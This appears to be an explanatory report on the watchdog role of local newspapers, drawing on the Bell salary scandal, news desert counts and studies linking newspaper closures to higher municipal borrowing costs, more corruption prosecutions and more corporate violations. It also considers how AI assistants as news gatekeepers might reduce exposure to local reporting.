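# AI assistants as news gatekeepers and the watchdog work of local newspapers

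## What did local newspapers do as watchdogs, and how many are gone?

Local newspapers have traditionally sent reporters to council meetings, courtrooms and school boards. Some of what those reporters write is accountability reporting, which checks how officials, public bodies and companies use their power and money. This reporting serves as a watchdog, meaning that someone outside an institution detects, exposes and deters wrongdoing or waste within it. In the United States, where most of the careful counting has been done, about 40% of local newspapers have disappeared since the mid-2000s.

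Late in that decline, people began getting information from AI assistants, which are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that answer questions in their own words, often after searching the web. Many also read AI search summaries, the AI-written answers that a search engine places above its links. Either tool can act as an AI intermediary between a reader and the original report, and both depend on reporting that somebody else paid for. Whether they make up for the loss of local papers or worsen it depends first on what the papers did.

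### The Bell case

Bell is a small, poor city about ten miles southeast of downtown Los Angeles. On July 15, 2010, Jeff Gottlieb and Ruben Vives of the Los Angeles Times reported that its city manager, Robert Rizzo, earned $787,637 a year. *Government officials' salaries* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) compared his pay with the US president's $400,000 and the $203,483 earned by the city manager of Dana Point, which had the same population as Bell. City records later showed that benefits raised Rizzo's total to more than $1.5 million a year (Los Angeles Times, *Benefits push Bell ex-manager's compensation to more than $1.5 million*). The paper won the Pulitzer Prize for Public Service for its coverage.

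Rizzo's pay started at $72,000 in 1993, reached $300,000 by September 2004 and rose another 47% ten months later. Four of the five part-time council members earned about $100,000 a year each. A council member in a city of Bell's size would normally have earned about $400 a month.

In 2005 California capped council pay in most ordinary cities. Bell's council got around the cap with a special election that year. The only item on the ballot was a proposal to become a "charter" city, with more control over its own affairs. The ballot text did not mention salaries, nobody filed an argument against the proposal, and it passed by 336 votes to 54. Council members then drew most of their pay for sitting on city boards, at $7,873.25 a month. On July 31, 2006, four of those boards met for one minute each.

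Bell's residents paid property tax at a rate of 1.55%, against a county average of 1.16%, yet by the 2009 accounts the city had cut community services by 21% and police training by 58%. The salaries of the police chief, the assistant city manager and Rizzo together equaled about a tenth of the general fund.

Much of it happened in public, with very little press coverage. A reporter in the audience could have timed the one-minute meetings or asked why a city needed a special election for a single item. But attending meetings would not have been enough. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Timeline Bell*, an administrative law judge in a later pension case found that the council had never approved the police chief's contract, and that keeping it secret was part of a plan by Rizzo and the assistant manager, Angela Spaccia. Gottlieb and Vives got their figures from documents they obtained under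 the California Public Records Act.

How much credit the newspaper deserves is debatable, because the county district attorney was already investigating council pay when the first story ran. But the head of the office's Public Integrity Division told the reporters that the administrators' salaries did not appear to break any law. Rizzo, Spaccia and the police chief resigned amid public anger within about ten days of publication, before prosecutors had charged anyone. In 2013 a jury convicted five current or former council members of misusing public money and acquitted a sixth. Rizzo pleaded no contest to 69 charges and received a 12-year prison sentence in 2014. Another jury convicted Spaccia, who received more than 11 years.

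### The watchdog chain

The Bell case followed the same steps as most accountability reporting. Someone attends a meeting or obtains records, notices something odd, verifies it and publishes it. Then the public reacts, and someone with the authority to impose a sanction does so.

People can have access to records and still not notice what is wrong with them. Rizzo's salary looked strange only when compared with salaries in other cities, and a retired city manager told the reporters he had never heard of anything close to it. People inside city hall had seen some of the numbers and done nothing. One councilman, Luis Artiga, thought his first cheque was "a miracle from God" because he had not known what his council job paid.

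To verify the story, reporters checked contracts, resolutions and minutes, then asked the officials to explain them. The officials mostly defended the pay. "If that's a number people choke on, maybe I'm in the wrong business," Rizzo told the paper.

Very few people in Bell read the Los Angeles Times before July 15, according to an account from the University of Southern California (USC), and the newspaper boxes on the main street held La Opinión and Hoy. The story reached residents anyway. A report can evidently prompt a public reaction in a place where hardly anyone subscribes to the paper that published it, as long as people there hear about it some other way.

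Oversight can fail in two ways. Production loss occurs when nobody makes the report, for example because no one requests the contracts. Exposure loss occurs when a report exists but people do not see it. A newspaper closure causes production loss directly. An AI intermediary could cause exposure loss by leaving a report out of its answers, and it could also cause production loss by taking away the income that paid the reporter.

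Newspapers can also deter misconduct before any of these steps. Officials who expect a reporter in the room, or a records request next month, may never propose the pay rise. Deterrence is hard to observe because a scandal that did not happen leaves no story to count. The evidence from Bell is only indirect. The secrecy around the police chief's contract suggests that Rizzo and Spaccia thought exposure would harm them, and the steepest rises came in years when they had little reason to expect it. Evidence from one city cannot establish what they would have done with a reporter at every meeting. Economists and political scientists have found better evidence by comparing public finances, companies and elections in many places before and after a paper closed.

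### Editors and AI assistants as gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is a person, organisation or system that decides which information reaches an audience. Newspaper editors are the classic example. AI assistants now do some of the same selecting, but in a different order and for a different audience.

Newspaper editors choose what to publish without waiting for readers to ask. The Los Angeles Times reported Rizzo's salary to people who didn't know to ask about it. An AI assistant usually waits for a question, then picks and rewrites material for the one person who asked. If a Bell resident had had a present-day assistant in 2009, the resident would have needed to suspect something before asking, and the assistant would then have found nothing because the figures were in unpublished contracts. An editor can send a reporter to get the contracts, but an assistant that answers from the web can only choose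 from what is already there.

Newspapers and AI assistants also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Every reader of a newspaper edition gets the same front page, so a rival paper or an annoyed resident can point to what is missing. An assistant's answers are private and can vary between users, which makes a pattern of omissions much harder to spot. AI search summaries are similar, except that users see them without choosing to consult an AI. Metzger (2025), in *State of Local News Report*, described people reading summaries of headlines and content without going to the sources, at a time when visits to newspaper websites were already falling.

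Even so, editors are not reliable gatekeepers. Bell's council raised its own pay for years within ten miles of one of the country's largest newsrooms. Editors with limited staff decide every day which towns to ignore, and for a long time those towns included Bell.

### How many papers are gone

The standard American count comes from the Local News Initiative at Northwestern University's Medill School, which defines a news desert as a county with no locally based news source. Older figures use other definitions, so numbers from different years and authors are not always comparable. Abernathy first used the term for a community without a local newspaper, then widened it in *The Expanding News Desert* (2018) to include communities with significantly diminished access to important local news.

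Medill's researchers are fairly strict about what counts as a newspaper. According to the Local News Initiative's *Methodology*, they read several editions where they can to check whether a paper covers government meetings, and they exclude advertising sheets, community newsletters, lifestyle magazines and anything published only monthly or every two weeks. They also track digital sites, ethnic media and public broadcasters. In 2026 they added commercial television newsrooms, according to the Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). That addition would have either lowered the number of news deserts or left it unchanged.

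The number rose anyway. The table compares Metzger's figures for 2025 with those in the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026).

| Medill's count | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| US counties with no local news source | 212 (up 6 in a year) | 238 (up 26 in a year) |
| Newspapers lost | 148 in a year, including mergers | 170 closures, July 2025 to August 2026 |
| Newspapers remaining | 5,419 | about 5,400 |
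| Of which dailies | 937 | nearly 900 |
| New local outlets | more than 300 in five years | about 300 in five years, 75 of them in the last year |

The rise of 26 counties is the largest in a single year since at least the start of the decade. Closures sped up, but probably by less than the headline numbers suggest. The 170 closures cover more than a year and work out at roughly 150 over twelve months, while the previous report's 148 losses included papers that merged with others. Where papers closed seems to have changed more than how fast they closed. In 2025 another 1,525 counties had only one news source left, usually a weekly, and would become news deserts if it closed.

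The loss is clearest in southern Illinois, where a 130-mile stretch across five counties now has essentially no local journalism. Illinois lost 30 papers, twice as many as any other state. The immediate causes were mostly familiar: the price of newsprint rose nearly 18% in a year, print advertising kept falling, and some owners retired without finding a buyer.

The total number of papers is a poor measure of a single year's losses. It barely changed between the two reports despite the closures, which suggests that rounding, new papers or additions to the database offset much of the loss. The long-run fall is much clearer, from nearly 9,000 papers in the mid-2000s to about 5,400.

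Startups replace some of the lost newspapers, but rarely in the same places. Metzger found in 2025 that more than 90% of digital-only local news sites were in metropolitan counties, while almost 80% of news deserts were mainly rural. News deserts are also poorer, with a median household income of $61,595 compared with $77,719 nationally, which makes it harder for a new outlet to find subscribers and advertisers. Public radio signals, including those from repeater stations, extend into 82% of news deserts, but receiving a station from several counties away does not mean a reporter attends local council meetings.

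### What the counts leave out

Bell would not appear as a news desert on Medill's map because it lies in Los Angeles County, which has plenty of news outlets. Kennedy (2025), in *Digital startups are a bright spot*, criticizes the map for the same problem in Massachusetts, where one small town may have a strong news outlet and the next town none. This is a large gap in the measure, because almost 70% of the newspapers that vanished between 2005 and 2025 were in mainly urban counties, which seldom end up with no outlets even if a particular suburb does.

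Staff cuts are the bigger omission from the count. A ghost newspaper still publishes but has too few reporters to cover its community. According to Abernathy's *The Rise of the Ghost Newspaper*, these papers typically have nobody covering routine government meetings, so residents hear little about a proposed tax rise or the candidates for local office. Medill's check on meeting coverage should exclude the papers with the least coverage, but a paper that covers a few meetings counts the same as one that covers them all.

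The Southern Illinoisan, a regional paper in Marion, Illinois, is still in business but has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly Parker, an investigative reporter who used to work there, told the Local News Initiative that the remaining staff do great work but "just can't cover much," and that no one routinely gets to the outlying counties.

American newspapers employed 91,550 people across all occupations in 2024, having lost more than three-quarters of their jobs since 2005. The number of papers fell by about 40% over roughly the same period, so the average surviving paper has far fewer employees than it used to. Some of the lost jobs were in printing and delivery, which matter less for oversight. But more than 60% of newsroom jobs have also gone, according to a Claremont McKenna College summary of an article on ghost newspapers.

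Another approach is to count journalists. The press-database company Muck Rack and the campaign group Rebuild Local News estimate the number of "local journalist equivalents", a count that adjusts for part-time work and for how much of a reporter's output is local. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) put the figure at 7.8 per 100,000 residents, down from about 40 in 2002. The previous year's estimate was 8.2, but the method has changed since, so the small drop may not be real.

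The same researchers sorted 4.2 million articles from the first three months of 2026 and found no education story that named a local community in 77% of counties. That figure is probably too high, because automatic sorting can miss stories that don't name a town and the database may not include every small print weekly. Rebuild Local News also represents publishers and unions that want public money for local journalism. Still, even if half of the counties counted as having no education stories did have some, the share without any would be about five times the share that Medill calls news deserts, which is under 8%.

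Systematic counts are rarer outside the United States, but Britain has seen a similar loss of reporters. The Cairncross Review, a government-commissioned inquiry into the British press, reported in 2019 that the number of full-time frontline journalists had fallen from an estimated 23,000 in 2007 to about 17,000. Those figures include national as well as local journalists.

American newsrooms have kept shrinking in 2026. Corbett (2026), in *Hedge Fund-Owned Publisher Lays Off Local Journalists From Papers Across the US*, reported in September that the McClatchy chain had laid off nearly 100 workers, and Lee Enterprises and USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, made severe cuts around the same time. Such layoffs don't increase the number of closures if the papers keep publishing.

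The larger papers matter beyond their own cities, since a metropolitan daily eventually requested Bell's contracts. Dick Tofel, a co-founder of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, expects the metropolitan papers owned by financial firms to go out of business, because he sees no long-term profit in how their owners run them. Papers with other owners are also at risk. In October 2026 the Blade, the daily in Toledo, Ohio, notified the state that it would stop publishing on December 31 and lay off 116 people, according to Editor and Publisher's *Toledo Blade files notice of Dec. 31 closure* (2026). That closure falls outside the period covered by Medill's 2026 count.

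## What happens to local government when a newspaper closes?

After a daily newspaper closes in the United States, local governments in its county pay slightly more to borrow money, and federal prosecutors file more corruption cases in the surrounding court district. The evidence on borrowing is stronger, because investors price bonds whether or not anyone has proved a crime. Both findings predate AI assistants, since the borrowing data end in 2015 and the corruption data in 2018.

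### Why coverage should affect spending

The economists Andrea Prat and David Strömberg built a model of how news coverage changes what politicians do. In the model, an incumbent has a fixed budget, B, spends some of it on public goods such as roads and schools, and keeps the rest. In a real city, the money the incumbent keeps might be a salary like Robert Rizzo's in Bell, or contracts for friends.

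A share of the voters, s, is informed. These voters see how good the public services are and use that to judge whether the incumbent deserves another term. The others vote without that information, so better services win no votes from them. The incumbent weighs the money kept now against the chance of controlling the budget again after the election. With a single group of voters, the effort that suits the incumbent best is

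e = s × B

and an effort of e costs e²/2. Suppose the budget is 1. If 80% of voters are informed, the incumbent spends 0.32 on the public and keeps 0.68. If only 40% are informed, public spending falls to 0.08 and the incumbent keeps 0.92. Those amounts depend on the model's assumptions about costs and voters, so only the direction carries over to a real city. Informed voters are also better at re-electing competent politicians, which means that a fall in s leaves weaker people in office too.

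In the model, s is the amount of coverage multiplied by the share of people who use the news media. Production loss lowers the amount of coverage, and exposure loss lowers the share of people who see it. Halving either factor halves s, so the two losses are equally harmful in the model. This is the main theoretical reason to think we can learn anything about AI intermediaries from newspaper closures. But a closure usually lowers both factors, so a study of closures can't measure exposure loss separately.

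The model also assumes that politicians fear only elections, but Rizzo was an appointed manager who never faced the voters. It leaves out prosecutors and lenders. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) added lenders in *Financing dies in darkness*. They reasoned that if a closure makes a local government less efficient, lending to it becomes riskier, so investors should want more interest.

### Borrowing costs after a closure

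American local governments pay for schools, hospitals and roads partly by selling municipal bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. The offering yield is the return investors get on a new bond, so it is roughly the interest rate the government pays. Investors compare yields in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point.

Gao and colleagues tracked 1,596 daily newspapers in 1,266 counties from 1996 to 2015 and matched them to about 348,000 bonds. They counted a closure when the number of dailies in a county fell from one year to the next. Their main sample has 204 closures, all in counties that had three or fewer dailies beforehand.

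Many of these closures were only partial. Of the 296 papers that dropped out of the data, 152 had cut back to publishing fewer than four days a week, 68 had closed or become part of another paper, and 59 had merged to form a new one. Medill's researchers would still count many of the 152 as newspapers. The results did not change significantly when Gao and colleagues left out the papers that had only cut back. Still, the study is best read as measuring the loss of a daily newspaper, after which a weekly may remain.

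The main comparison is between bonds issued at least three years after a closure and bonds issued in the same state and year by counties that had lost no paper. The three-year wait is used because municipal bonds seldom trade, so their prices adjust slowly. The comparison adjusts for each bond's maturity, size, credit rating and insurance, and for the county's population, income and job growth. After these adjustments, offering yields were 5.5 basis points higher after a closure, and yields in later trading were 6.4 basis points higher.

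Plain averages show the same pattern. Before a closure, the affected counties' bonds paid 1.5 basis points less than similar bonds elsewhere in their state, and afterwards they paid 3 basis points more.

Nearly all of the increase was on revenue bonds, which a government repays from the income of a particular project such as a hospital. Their offering yields rose by 10.6 basis points. State governments rarely regulate revenue bonds, and a badly run project may not earn enough to repay its debt, so outside scrutiny plausibly matters more for these bonds. Yields on general obligation bonds, which a government repays from taxes, rose by only 2.1 basis points from their level before the closure, too little to distinguish from chance.

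### What the increase costs

The best-known number from the study is $650,000 for each bond issue. It comes from multiplying an average issue of $65 million by 10 basis points, or 0.1%, and then by ten years:

$65 million × 0.001 × 10 = $650,000

Ten basis points is close to the estimate for revenue bonds and nearly twice the estimate for all bonds, which is 5.5 basis points. At 5.5 basis points, the cost is $357,500 over the life of the loan, or $35,750 a year. For a general obligation bond, at 2.1 basis points, the cost would be $136,500 over the life of the loan, and there might be no cost at all.

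Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, which extends the bond findings to the whole country, assumes a reporter earns about $60,000. Even at the lower average, the extra interest on one bond issue would cover a little over half of that salary, and many counties have several issues outstanding at once.

Hiring the reporter might not lower the interest, though. Gao and colleagues also found 42 counties that gained a daily newspaper, where yields fell by one basis point, a statistically insignificant change. The new papers were mostly small, while the ones that closed had often been in the area for decades. A replacement may need years to build the old paper's contacts and knowledge.

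### Could a weak local economy explain it?

A town in decline may lose its newspaper and its creditworthiness at the same time, without either causing the other. To test for this, Gao and colleagues checked whether yields also rose in places and on bonds where losing a newspaper should make little difference. None of the changes in the right-hand column of the table is statistically significant.

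| Comparison | Change where a lost paper should matter (basis points) | Change where it should matter little (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 6.4 in the county that lost the paper | −0.9 in a neighboring county |
| Papers before the loss | 10.3 in counties with three or fewer | −1.5 in counties with four or more |
| Kind of loss | 12.9 for losses other than mergers | 5.5 for mergers |
| Credit rating | 6.2 for bonds below the top rating | −0.6 for bonds with the top rating |

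Bond yields in counties that lost a newspaper rose by 7.3 basis points relative to neighboring counties that had similar populations and kept their own papers. A regional slump is an unlikely explanation because it should have hurt both. About 82% of a newspaper's circulation was inside its home county, so relatively few readers in the neighboring county would have lost a paper when it closed. A factory that shut in only one of the counties could still produce the same gap.

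Counties with at least four papers presumably had other reporters who could carry on the work. This comparison is weaker than it looks because only 12 of the 216 closures that Gao and colleagues identified were in such counties. The merger results make sense if the merged paper kept most of its journalists.

The effect was also larger where government faced less scrutiny from others. Earlier research had found worse government in states whose capital is far from most of the population. After a newspaper closed, yields rose by 12.3 basis points in those states and by 5.5 in the others.

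In another test, Gao and colleagues used Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took an estimated $5 billion in advertising from local papers between 2000 and 2007. Its arrival made closures more likely for reasons that had little to do with a county's finances. Economists call such an outside influence an instrument, and it is valid only if it affects the outcome only through closures. Craigslist tended to launch in prosperous cities, so the researchers excluded those cities and studied nearby counties.

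In counties within 30 miles of a new Craigslist site, the probability of a newspaper closure rose by 9.6 percentage points. A predicted closure was linked to a 43.7 basis point increase in municipal bond yields. Multiplying the two implies that a new Craigslist site raised yields in those counties by an average of 4.2 basis points, or 6.1 with a 90-mile radius.

Gao and colleagues present this range of 4 to 6 basis points as close to their main estimate, but it is the average effect of Craigslist's arrival across every county it reached, and most of those counties lost no newspaper because of it. The matching estimate for an actual closure is 44 to 61 basis points, which is four to six times their main figure for revenue bonds and too large to take literally. Craigslist probably also weakened papers that stayed open, and the calculation would attribute the harm from their lost coverage to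 the closures. That harm would still come from losing journalism, but Craigslist also changed local job and housing markets, and the estimate would include any effect of those changes on bond yields. The test therefore supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence about its size.

The evidence that newspaper closures raise borrowing costs is fairly good, but the exact size of the increase is less certain, and its statistical significance is probably overstated. The study treated bond issues as mostly independent evidence, although many came from the same county and shared the same closure. Its main comparison also uses one average starting level for all the counties that later lost a paper, rather than a separate level for each county. A different test avoids this second problem by following the same bonds before and after a closure, and it found a larger increase of 11.1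 basis points. No independent team appears to have published a replication.

Some features of the study would make the effect look smaller than it is. The papers that closed had been publishing about 150 articles a year on local government budgets. That fell to 130 in the year before closure and 80 in the year of closure, so some of the lost oversight falls in the "before" period. Papers in the comparison counties were also shrinking, which makes those counties a poor stand-in for counties with healthy newspapers. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Public corruption prosecutions rise where nonprofit news outlets flourish, research finds*, the political scientist Erik Peterson studied 70 American newspapers from 1994 to 2014 and linked every loss of 12 reporters to 500 fewer political stories a year.

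### Worse government or less information?

Higher yields may mean that officials became wasteful, or that investors know less about a town once its newspaper has gone and charge more for the uncertainty. Gao and colleagues found signs of both. In the first 90 days after a bond went on sale, its price varied about 5% more from trade to trade in counties that had lost a paper, which suggests that buyers were less sure what it was worth. Taxpayers pay the higher rate in either case. Software that read public budgets for investors could reduce their uncertainty without improving how officials behave.

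The best evidence of worse government comes from how officials borrowed. In an advance refunding, a government takes out new debt to retire an old bond well before the contract allows early repayment. Earlier research found that 85% of these deals lose money. A bond normally had about a 3% chance of an advance refunding each year. After a newspaper closed, that chance rose by 0.42 percentage points, or roughly 14%. Officials also became about three percentage points more likely to sell bonds through private negotiation with an underwriter, which usually costs more than inviting bids. Few residents would hear about either choice unless a reporter explained it.

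The findings on pay, staffing, taxes and deficits attract more attention but are weaker. Compared with other counties in the same year, counties that had lost a paper had:

- a share of local wages going to county government employees that was 1.3 percentage points higher, worth about $1.4 million in the median county
- about four more government employees per 1,000 residents
- $84.60 more tax revenue per resident
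- a deficit $52.76 larger per resident

These comparisons don't account for what each county was like before the closure. A county that had always had a large public payroll would count as evidence of the closure's effect if it later lost its newspaper. The pay and staffing figures are also hard to reconcile. Four extra employees per 1,000 residents is roughly 300 people in a county of 70,000, who would cost far more than $1.4 million a year. Higher taxes may also pay for better services, which the study did not measure.

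### The Harvey bonds

Harvey, Illinois, a poor and mostly Black suburb of Chicago, went for decades without its own newspaper. According to Rebuild Local News, city officials sold bonds between 2008 and 2010, supposedly to develop a hotel, but diverted at least $1.7 million of the money into the city's general operations. The comptroller received about $269,000 in undisclosed payments. The city had also stopped getting the independent annual audits that state law required.

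The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, obtained an emergency court order in 2014. The mayor settled fraud charges and accepted a permanent ban from the bond business. By 2025 Harvey was $164 million in debt and had cut its public safety workforce by about 40% to keep up payments. The city asked the state to oversee it as financially distressed, but the Illinois Department of Revenue refused in February 2026.

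The lack of a newspaper can't explain all of this. Auditors should have caught the diversion too, and a city can run up $164 million in debt for many reasons. But the case does show the risk investors face in a town no one is watching. It also shows that a regulator can do part of a newspaper's job, although in Harvey the regulator stepped in at least four years after the city sold the bonds. In 2021, a resident who could not find basic information about the city founded a local news outlet, the Harvey World Herald.

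Harvey is in Cook County, alongside Chicago's daily newspapers, so a county-level study of bonds would probably miss it, as it would miss Bell. According to Gao and colleagues, Bell had its own small paper, the Bell, Maywood, Cudahy Community News, until it shut down in the late 1990s.

### Federal corruption cases

Matherly and Greenwood (2023) looked for a more direct sign of misconduct in *No News is Bad News*, published in MIS Quarterly in 2024. They studied the closure of 65 major American dailies and the corruption charges that federal prosecutors filed between 1996 and 2018. They chose large newspapers because small ones seldom have the money for investigations. In the 50 closed newspapers whose archives they could search, about 1.1% of articles mentioned corruption, compared with 0.4% in other newspapers.

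Researchers compared changes in federal court districts that had lost a major daily with changes over the same years in districts that hadn't. This method, called difference in differences, controls for lasting differences between districts and for national trends. After a closure, the number of cases per resident rose by 7.3%, charges by 6.8% and defendants by 6%. The data contain about 92,000 cases, or a little over 40 per district each year, so the increase is roughly three extra cases a year in an average district.

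Before the closures, the number of cases in districts that lost papers had followed a similar trend to the number in other districts. It rose only slightly in the first year after a closure and was about 14% higher by the ninth. A newer statistical method, designed for events that happen at different times in different places, gave a slightly larger average increase of 8.9%.

In these figures, "corruption" includes bribery and embezzlement, but also fraud and schemes to defraud, which people outside government also commit. Matherly and Greenwood got similar results with a list of crimes from earlier research. They also studied Brazil, where 65 dailies closed between 2011 and 2021. The number of cases there rose by about 13%, but the estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

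### More corruption or more detection?

Prosecutors can only charge crimes they find out about, so an increase in cases might mean more crime or better detection. But losing a newspaper is unlikely to improve detection. If reporters had been passing tips to investigators, losing those tips should have reduced the number of cases, and the real increase in corruption would be larger than the measured one.

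Matherly and Greenwood also checked whether prosecutors had become more aggressive. Drug cases did not increase after closures, and sentences and fines for corruption stayed about the same, which suggests that prosecutors weren't raising their case counts by charging minor offenses. Federal prosecutors told them in interviews that corruption was always a top priority and that most cases came from the FBI or other agencies. Those agencies would have no obvious reason to investigate more because a local newspaper had closed.

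The timing, however, makes it hard to attribute the early part of the increase to crimes that began after the paper closed. For 1,383 of the cases, Matherly and Greenwood found charging documents that mentioned dates, and the earliest date was on average about nine years before the charge. If closures tempted officials into new schemes, most of the resulting cases should have appeared late, yet cases were already rising within two or three years. Some schemes do come to light quickly, and officials who were already stealing may have become greedier or more careless.

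The reason for the increase is also unclear. Matherly and Greenwood tested whether worse candidates had won office and whether governments had lost a kind of auditor, and found support for neither. They suspect that officials had overestimated the threat from newspapers and so took more risks once the paper closed, even though law enforcement uncovers most corruption itself. This would mean that newspapers had deterred corruption, but Matherly and Greenwood acknowledge that they have little direct evidence for it.

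Usher and Kim-Leffingwell (2024), in *How Loud Does the Watchdog Bark*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from similar data. They studied federal prosecutions of public officials from 2003 to 2019 and found no significant relationship between prosecutions and the number of newspaper jobs in a district, The Journalist's Resource reports. But prosecutions were more common where newspaper circulation was higher, and they rose after a nonprofit news outlet opened, especially a well-funded one. The researchers took the extra prosecutions as a sign that watchdog reporting was working.

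A rise in prosecutions is a bad sign in one study and a good sign in the other. Both interpretations could be right if closures encourage crime and new outlets help expose it. The studies also measure different things, since a district can lose many newspaper jobs without losing a major daily. But donors may fund newsrooms in places where corruption is already a public concern, in which case prosecutions would have risen anyway.

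The increase in corruption cases after a major daily closes looks real. More corruption is a more likely explanation than better detection, mainly because nobody has offered a good reason why detection would improve. The bond findings give this explanation some support because they don't depend on what prosecutors notice, but it is still much less certain than the effect on borrowing costs.

### Online news as a substitute

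Gao and colleagues tested whether newspaper closures matter less in states where more people use the internet, since online scrutiny might replace what a printed paper provided. Yields rose by 9 basis points after a closure in states with low internet use and by 6.6 in states with high use, but the difference was not statistically significant.

After a newspaper closed, local government bond yields rose significantly even in states with high internet use, so being online did not fully replace a newspaper. The test can't establish that the internet didn't help, though it is often read that way. The estimated gap between high-use and low-use states is so imprecise that the true gap could be zero or as much as 9 basis points, which is the whole effect in the low-use states. The test also measures how many people used the internet for any purpose, not whether anyone was reporting on the council.

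Matherly and Greenwood recorded when several kinds of online competitor opened in each district, including nonprofit newsrooms, good-quality digital news sites and the neighborhood news network Patch. They also included "pink slime" sites, which look like local newspapers but mostly carry partisan content and recycled press releases. None had a statistically significant relationship with the number of corruption cases, and the increase after a newspaper closure remained about the same size.

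Greenwood later wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review (2025) that digital sites "didn't make much of a difference." The data don't justify that much confidence about nonprofit newsrooms. Their opening was associated with about 4% fewer cases, but the margin of error runs from 12% fewer to 4% more, which includes a benefit large enough to cancel out the effect of a newspaper closure. The analysis also tested only whether new outlets changed the number of cases in general, not whether they helped more in districts that had just lost a paper.

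Online outlets have also changed since then. Dermot Murphy, who co-wrote the bond study, told Poynter (2026) that most of the digital outlets he and his colleagues studied were repackaging national news or other people's local stories. He now sees "the emergence of good organizations" that send reporters to cover their communities. Neither study can show how well those newer organizations replace a daily paper.

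AI assistants are too recent to appear in either study. The closest comparison is with the sites that repackaged other people's work, because an assistant that summarizes published articles is more like those sites than like a newsroom with a reporter at city hall. This evidence shows no sign that repackaging made officials more careful. The comparison is loose, since an assistant can also answer questions about a budget document that no journalist has covered.

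A 2023 Florida law may provide better evidence about what happens when residents lose exposure to local information. American governments have traditionally had to announce zoning changes, budget hearings and elections in a newspaper. The law let Florida's local governments post these notices on a county website instead, so the information is still public, but residents no longer come across it while reading the paper. According to ProMarket, Kimberlyn Munevar, Anya Nakhmurina and Delphine Samuels are using the change to study citizen engagement. Samuels's *Newspaper notice as a government transparency mechanism* reports that governments in counties with such a website used newspaper notices significantly less after the law changed. Rebuild Local News cites the study, along with two older ones, as evidence that voter participation and civic engagement fall when communities lose local news.

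## What happens to companies, voters and elections when a newspaper closes?

After a daily newspaper closes in the United States, federal agencies penalize the local sites of large companies somewhat more often. Where newspapers write less about politics, residents know less about candidates, but the effect on turnout is small in most studies. Nearly all of this evidence comes from before people used AI assistants.

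### Company violations

Jonas Heese, who studies corporate crime at Harvard Business School, doubted that local papers did much to restrain companies. He told Nieman Reports that social media or nonprofit groups might do this instead. In *When the local newspaper leaves town* (2022), Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter tested this by studying 33 closures of daily newspapers, which affected 45 counties.

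Their data came from Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties of at least $5,000. In the sample, 44 federal agencies penalized 10,647 facilities of publicly traded companies for 26,450 violations from 2000 to 2017. About 57% of the violations involved workplace safety and 11% were environmental. The researchers followed each affected facility from three years before a newspaper closure to three years after, and compared it with facilities in the same state and year in counties that had not lost a paper.

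They report that violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The 15.2% figure covers penalties of every kind, so Rebuild Local News is wrong to call it a jump in environmental violations.

Heese and his colleagues concluded from the gap between the two percentages that violations had also become more serious. The gap probably comes from how they measured the outcomes. Most facilities have no violations in a given year, so the researchers used the logarithm of one plus the number of violations, and of one plus the penalties in dollars. Suppose a facility goes from a clean record to one violation with a $15,000 fine, which is about the median. The two measures rise by:

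- violations: log(1 + 1) − log(1) = 0.69
- penalties: log(1 + 15,000) − log(1) = 9.6

If an extra 1.5% of facilities received an ordinary fine each year, the averages would rise by 0.010 and 0.144, close to the published estimates of 0.011 and 0.152. A few more ordinary fines could therefore explain almost all of both results, and neither estimate is a percentage change in the usual sense.

Heese and colleagues also matched facilities affected by a newspaper closure with similar ones elsewhere in the state. By the same conversion, roughly 7.3% of the affected facilities were fined in a given year after the closure, against 6.3% of the matched ones, an increase of about a sixth. Their estimate that each closure adds $1.2 million in penalties is much less reliable, because it applies the 15.2% to an average of nearly $198,000 per facility a year. A few enormous penalties, including one of $2.6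 billion, inflate that average.

Several checks suggest that the closures caused the increase. Affected facilities had not been getting worse in the years before the paper closed, and the effect was concentrated in counties with only one local newspaper. The effect was about the same size, though less statistically certain, when the researchers compared facilities of the same company in the same year. Workplace safety inspections did not increase after closures, so more inspections are an unlikely explanation. Toxic releases also rose by about 18% at the 862 facilities with data. Companies must report these releases even when they are legal, so the figure doesn't depend on inspectors finding violations.

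A test using the arrival of Craigslist is less convincing. Craigslist raised the chance of a closure by less than half a percentage point in this sample, and the resulting estimate of the effect on penalties is too large to believe. The study also depends on just 33 closures. It is still fairly good evidence that companies broke more rules, although the increase was modest.

Newer studies look at finance. According to Rebuild Local News, Ma, Stice, Stice and Zhang (2025) found that lenders charged companies roughly 30 basis points more where local news had declined, and Li, Peng and Zhang (2025) linked the loss of local news to financial misconduct. The group's mistake over the 15.2% figure is a reason to be cautious about these brief summaries.

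### DuPont and the Parkersburg press

A newspaper that stays open may still leave a powerful local company alone. From 1951 to 2013, the chemical company DuPont released PFOA, a toxic substance it used to make Teflon, into the air, ground and drinking water around Parkersburg, West Virginia. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal company documents to explain why nobody stopped it for so long.

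DuPont was the town's biggest employer and nearly the only major advertiser in the local media. The few victims who came forward said no local journalist would cover the story. Local outlets instead attacked the plaintiffs and their lawyers. Many residents were hostile too. When the Tennants, whose animals had died next to a DuPont landfill, entered a restaurant, people walked out.

National newspapers did not need DuPont's advertising, but they had little interest in a chemical that seemed to affect a few towns on the Ohio border. They covered it intensively only in the early 2000s and mid-2010s, after lawsuits produced documents that reporters could safely quote.

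The delay made pollution cheaper for DuPont. In 1984 its executives learned that PFOA had reached local water supplies and chose to keep using it without paying to reduce emissions. Shapira and Zingales calculate that even if the executives had foreseen a $1 billion penalty, this choice could have been profitable if they thought the chance of punishment was below 19%. They also calculate that $1 billion paid in 2017 was equivalent to $100 million in 1984, which implies a discount rate of about 7% a year. At that rate, the same penalty ten years earlier would have cost DuPont about twice as much in 1984 terms. A newspaper can therefore help deter wrongdoing by exposing it sooner, even if it would have come out eventually.

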